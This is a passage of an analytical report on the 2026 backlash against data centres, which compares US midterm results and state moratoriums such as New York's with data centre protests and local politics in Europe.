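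It is much harder to show that data centres decided any of these races. The same report found that data centres were not among the top issues for most voters. Democrats also gained a net 262 seats in state legislatures in the first two days of counting, so they were doing well almost everywhere. Tucker said the pledge on data centres was critical to winning in Texas, where ranchers feared for their water, but a winning candidate may not be a reliable judge of why people voted.

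Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 Republicans who had lost their seats in the House of Representatives by the time it went to press had records in favour of faster AI adoption. This statistic is weaker than it looks, because the article gives no comparable figure for Republicans who kept their seats. If most of them had similar records, the statistic shows only that Republicans lost seats. A fairer test would compare Republicans with different records in similar districts.

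Leading the Future, a political fund whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, spent millions on the elections but achieved little, Ruddock reports. In South Carolina, the defeated senator, Darline Graham, had received $4.5 million from donors linked to AI, which gave Andrews another line of attack.

### The American campaigns before the vote

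The elections followed at least a year of local disputes. More than 500 American jurisdictions had already approved moratoriums or bans, Arria reports, citing the technology news site The Information. A figure of more than 500 has also circulated for the number of organisations in an American coalition, most likely the Stop Data Centers Coalition that Food & Water Watch introduced in June. The two figures are easy to confuse, but only the moratoriums and bans have legal force.

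**New York.** On 4 June 2026 the State Assembly passed a bill for a one-year moratorium. The Senate passed it later the same day by 43 votes to 17, according to TechInformed's *New York may temporarily freeze new large data centers*. The governor, Kathy Hochul, had earlier suggested that local governments were better placed to decide, as Washington Examiner's *New York on track to pass yearlong data center ban* reports. But on 14 July Hochul ordered a narrower pause, the first to cover a whole American state:

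| | The legislature's bill | The governor's order |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 20 MW or more | 50 MW or more |
| Length | One year | Until the state finishes an impact study |
| Effect | Stops new state environmental approvals | Pauses state environmental permits for projects with incomplete applications |
| Exemptions | Renewals, modifications and projects already under construction | Data centres mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research |
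| Position in early December | On its way to the governor | In force |

The bill would also permanently create a separate class of electricity and water rates for data centres over 20 MW and set labour standards for building those over 5 MW, according to Broadband Breakfast's *New York Assembly Approves One Year Pause on Large Data Centers*. Its sponsor, Senator Kristen Gonzalez, spoke at a rally on the issue on 2 December. *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far Enough* (Dalban, 2026) reports that many residents of upstate New York and environmental campaigners want Governor Hochul to sign the bill. It would not become law if she vetoed it or left it unsigned for 30 days, according to the law firm Mintz (2026).

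Each of the three 26 MW towers in Amsterdam would be big enough for the bill to cover on its own, but the governor's order would cover them only if they were counted as a single project. The order also does not affect local permits, so a developer can continue to pursue those while waiting for the state.

The condition for ending New York's pause on large data center permitting is clearer than the European coalition's. Foley & Lardner's *New York just pressed pause on large data center permitting* (2026) explains that the order has no fixed deadline and lasts until officials complete a study of the effects on the grid, water, air and host communities. Hochul expects this to take about a year. The Irish campaigners want a similar condition.

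New York had good reason to worry about its grid. In May, developers of large projects were asking to connect nearly 12 GW, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). That is almost as much as the capacity of all data centres in the European Union. As in Britain, many of these projects may never be built.

Maine's legislature passed an 18-month moratorium before New York did, but Governor Janet Mills, also a Democrat, vetoed it in April. Pingree's election makes a second attempt more likely to succeed. Three local votes in Maine produced six-month moratoriums in November.

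*Seattle puts 1-year pause on new large data centers* (Seattle DJC, 2026) reports that Seattle's city council approved a one-year moratorium on large data centres on 9 June. Other cities in Washington State, including Burien and Federal Way, had passed similar measures by early July, according to *Federal Way passes 1-year moratorium on data centers* (Josie, 2026). Unless the council has shortened it, Seattle's moratorium will last until about June 2027. It gives the city a year to write rules, as the halt that Amsterdam began in 2019 did.

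Opponents in Indiana mostly fought data centres one project at a time. The AI Now Institute counted at least 13 that authorities had rejected or developers had withdrawn by December 2025 because of local resistance. Citizens Action Coalition, a consumer and environmental group, had called for a statewide moratorium. The count is a year old, and the number has probably risen as opposition has grown elsewhere in the country. It is unclear how many of the withdrawn projects returned in another form or moved to another town.

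### Did the American backlash spur the European protests?

The election result came too late to cause the days of action. On 20 October, two weeks before Americans voted, Geef Tegengas published its call for action on 6 November. The group probably chose the date to coincide with the European protests, so other organisers must also have known it by then. British campaigners had used the name and the format in February, and Italy's committees had filled a square in Milan on 10 October.

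The organisers could have chosen the weekend because they expected data centre opponents to do well in the American midterms, but none of them seems to have said so. Europe's national leaders were also due to discuss AI in Dublin a week later, which would have been an equally good reason. The date may also have had nothing to do with either event.

In its report on the Amsterdam break-in, the Associated Press wrote that the demonstrations "come days after" the American elections. It did not claim that the elections caused the protests, though a hurried reader could easily infer this.

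The weaker claim that American campaigns gave Europeans examples to follow is plausible. By November, campaigners anywhere could point to New York as proof that a large, rich place could pause construction without closing existing data centres. The governor's order came two weeks before Thorne and colleagues published their case for a European moratorium, although a paper with four authors was probably well under way by then.

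The halts in Amsterdam and Dublin began years before New York's order, so Europeans did not need to get the idea of a moratorium from Americans. If either movement borrowed the idea, Americans more likely took it from Europe, but there is no good evidence of that either.

There is just as little evidence of contacts. The AI Now Institute published an American guide to stopping data centres in December 2025, and the guide's acknowledgements list dozens of American organisations but none of the European groups behind the coalition. The institute's ideas may still have reached European campaigners, because its earlier work on AI also covered the European Union. The coalition's documented connections are with British, Irish, Spanish, German and Dutch groups, which worked together on a poll as early as 2025.

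Local disputes, such as those over Google's tree felling in Finland and household bills in Ireland, also explain most of the protests without American influence. The organisers the press quoted most often, including Owen Espley, Nathan Timmer, Rosi Leonard and Caro Weber, talked about their own governments and the companies they opposed. None of them credited American campaigners in those quotations.

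American politics gave some protesters a reason to protest, regardless of what American voters thought of data centres. Geef Tegengas objected that Microsoft hosts data for the US immigration agency ICE, and many Europeans worried about relying on companies that the US government can pressure.

The vote most likely helped the protests get international press coverage, because it had made data centres a major news subject that week and editors could present Amsterdam as a continuation of the same story. CNA's *Protesters break into Microsoft data centre site in Amsterdam* (2026) even used the sentence about the midterms as its page description. But a break-in at a Microsoft site with more than 200 arrests would have made international news in any week, and it is impossible to measure how much the election added.

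The size of later protests does not suggest that the result led many more Europeans to protest. The march in Edinburgh on 14 November was larger than any on the days of action, but its organisers had already asked people to keep the date free. The Helsinki march on 6 December was smaller than the one a month earlier, even though Greta Thunberg attended.

### Support from political parties

American politicians divide over data centres largely by party. Newsweek rated members of Congress from 1 (most sceptical) to 5 (most enthusiastic). On data centres, Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97, a much wider gap than on AI safety, jobs, regulation or national security. President Trump wrote in August that communities would refuse data centres only if they wanted to be "backwards and poor".

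Voters seem less divided. A measure that wins 70 per cent of the vote in an Ohio town very probably has support from both parties. In Wisconsin, Crowley's Republican opponent pressed the Democrat to take a harder line. Ohio's defeated Republican senator, Jon Husted, had sponsored an unsuccessful bill to stop households and small businesses from having to pay for grid upgrades that data centres need. The veto in Maine and Hochul's early reluctance show that Democrats were also divided.

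In Europe, the division is mostly between parties in government and smaller or opposition parties. Labour ministers in Britain, a centre-right prime minister in Finland and the governing parties in Ireland all want more data centres. Support for the protesters has come mainly from the left and from parties such as the Dutch Party for the Animals, though in Ireland the socially conservative Aontú has also criticised the cost to households. No governing party in a European country with a November protest appears to support a general moratorium.

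This helps explain why American opponents could turn local anger into votes for major candidates, while European opponents mostly had to march or petition. Finland's election in April 2027 may be the first test of whether the issue can also win votes for major candidates in a European country.

### Bills in America, power over technology in Europe

Americans complained most about money. Democratic candidates linked data centres to rising electricity prices and to tax breaks for rich companies. The research group Good Jobs First put the projected cost of Texas's sales tax exemption at nearly $3.3 billion. Brown accused Husted of giving away $2.5 billion. Water was the other frequent complaint, especially in dry rural areas.

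A tax break is an easy target in an election because candidates can promise to abolish it without opposing every data centre, only the terms on which companies build. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an American industry body, replied that towns could lose tax revenue and payments from technology companies if the winning candidates impose moratoriums. His argument is strongest where a site pays large property taxes, and weaker where the state has already given up much of the revenue through tax breaks.

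The European coalition wanted to "prevent our democracy being taken hostage by big tech", according to the Deccan Chronicle. Many of its supporters also objected to surveillance, military uses or AI itself. These concerns were much less prominent in the American campaigns that won in November, perhaps because candidates need a majority and so choose a complaint that most voters share, while a coalition of activists can include people with much less popular reasons.

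The contrast is far from complete. Household bills were a main theme in Dublin, and American campaigners in Memphis were fighting pollution from a data centre owned by Elon Musk's xAI. European protesters cared just as much as Americans about local water, noise and land. They differed mainly in what their national campaigns emphasised.

### What a town can do

Residents of American towns can often make binding decisions at the ballot box, a power that residents of few European towns have. In Ohio, voters changed town charters to ban data centres. In Wilmington they refused to rezone four pieces of land, so developers could not build on them. Finland's citizens' initiative, by contrast, only obliges Parliament to consider a proposal. Dutch and British campaigners have mainly relied on objections, petitions and the courts.

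European councils can still stop projects, as two Danish municipalities did in October. But ministers overruled South Dublin's councillors and the English council that had rejected the data centre at Iver.

Local governments in the United States also have limited power over data centres. A town can ban them only within its own boundaries, and the state can often override local rules. In Tucson, Arizona, the city council rejected Amazon Web Services' Project Blue, but the developer continued with it, according to the AI Now Institute. Opponents then pressed for an ordinance on large water users, which could at least restrict how the data centre operates.
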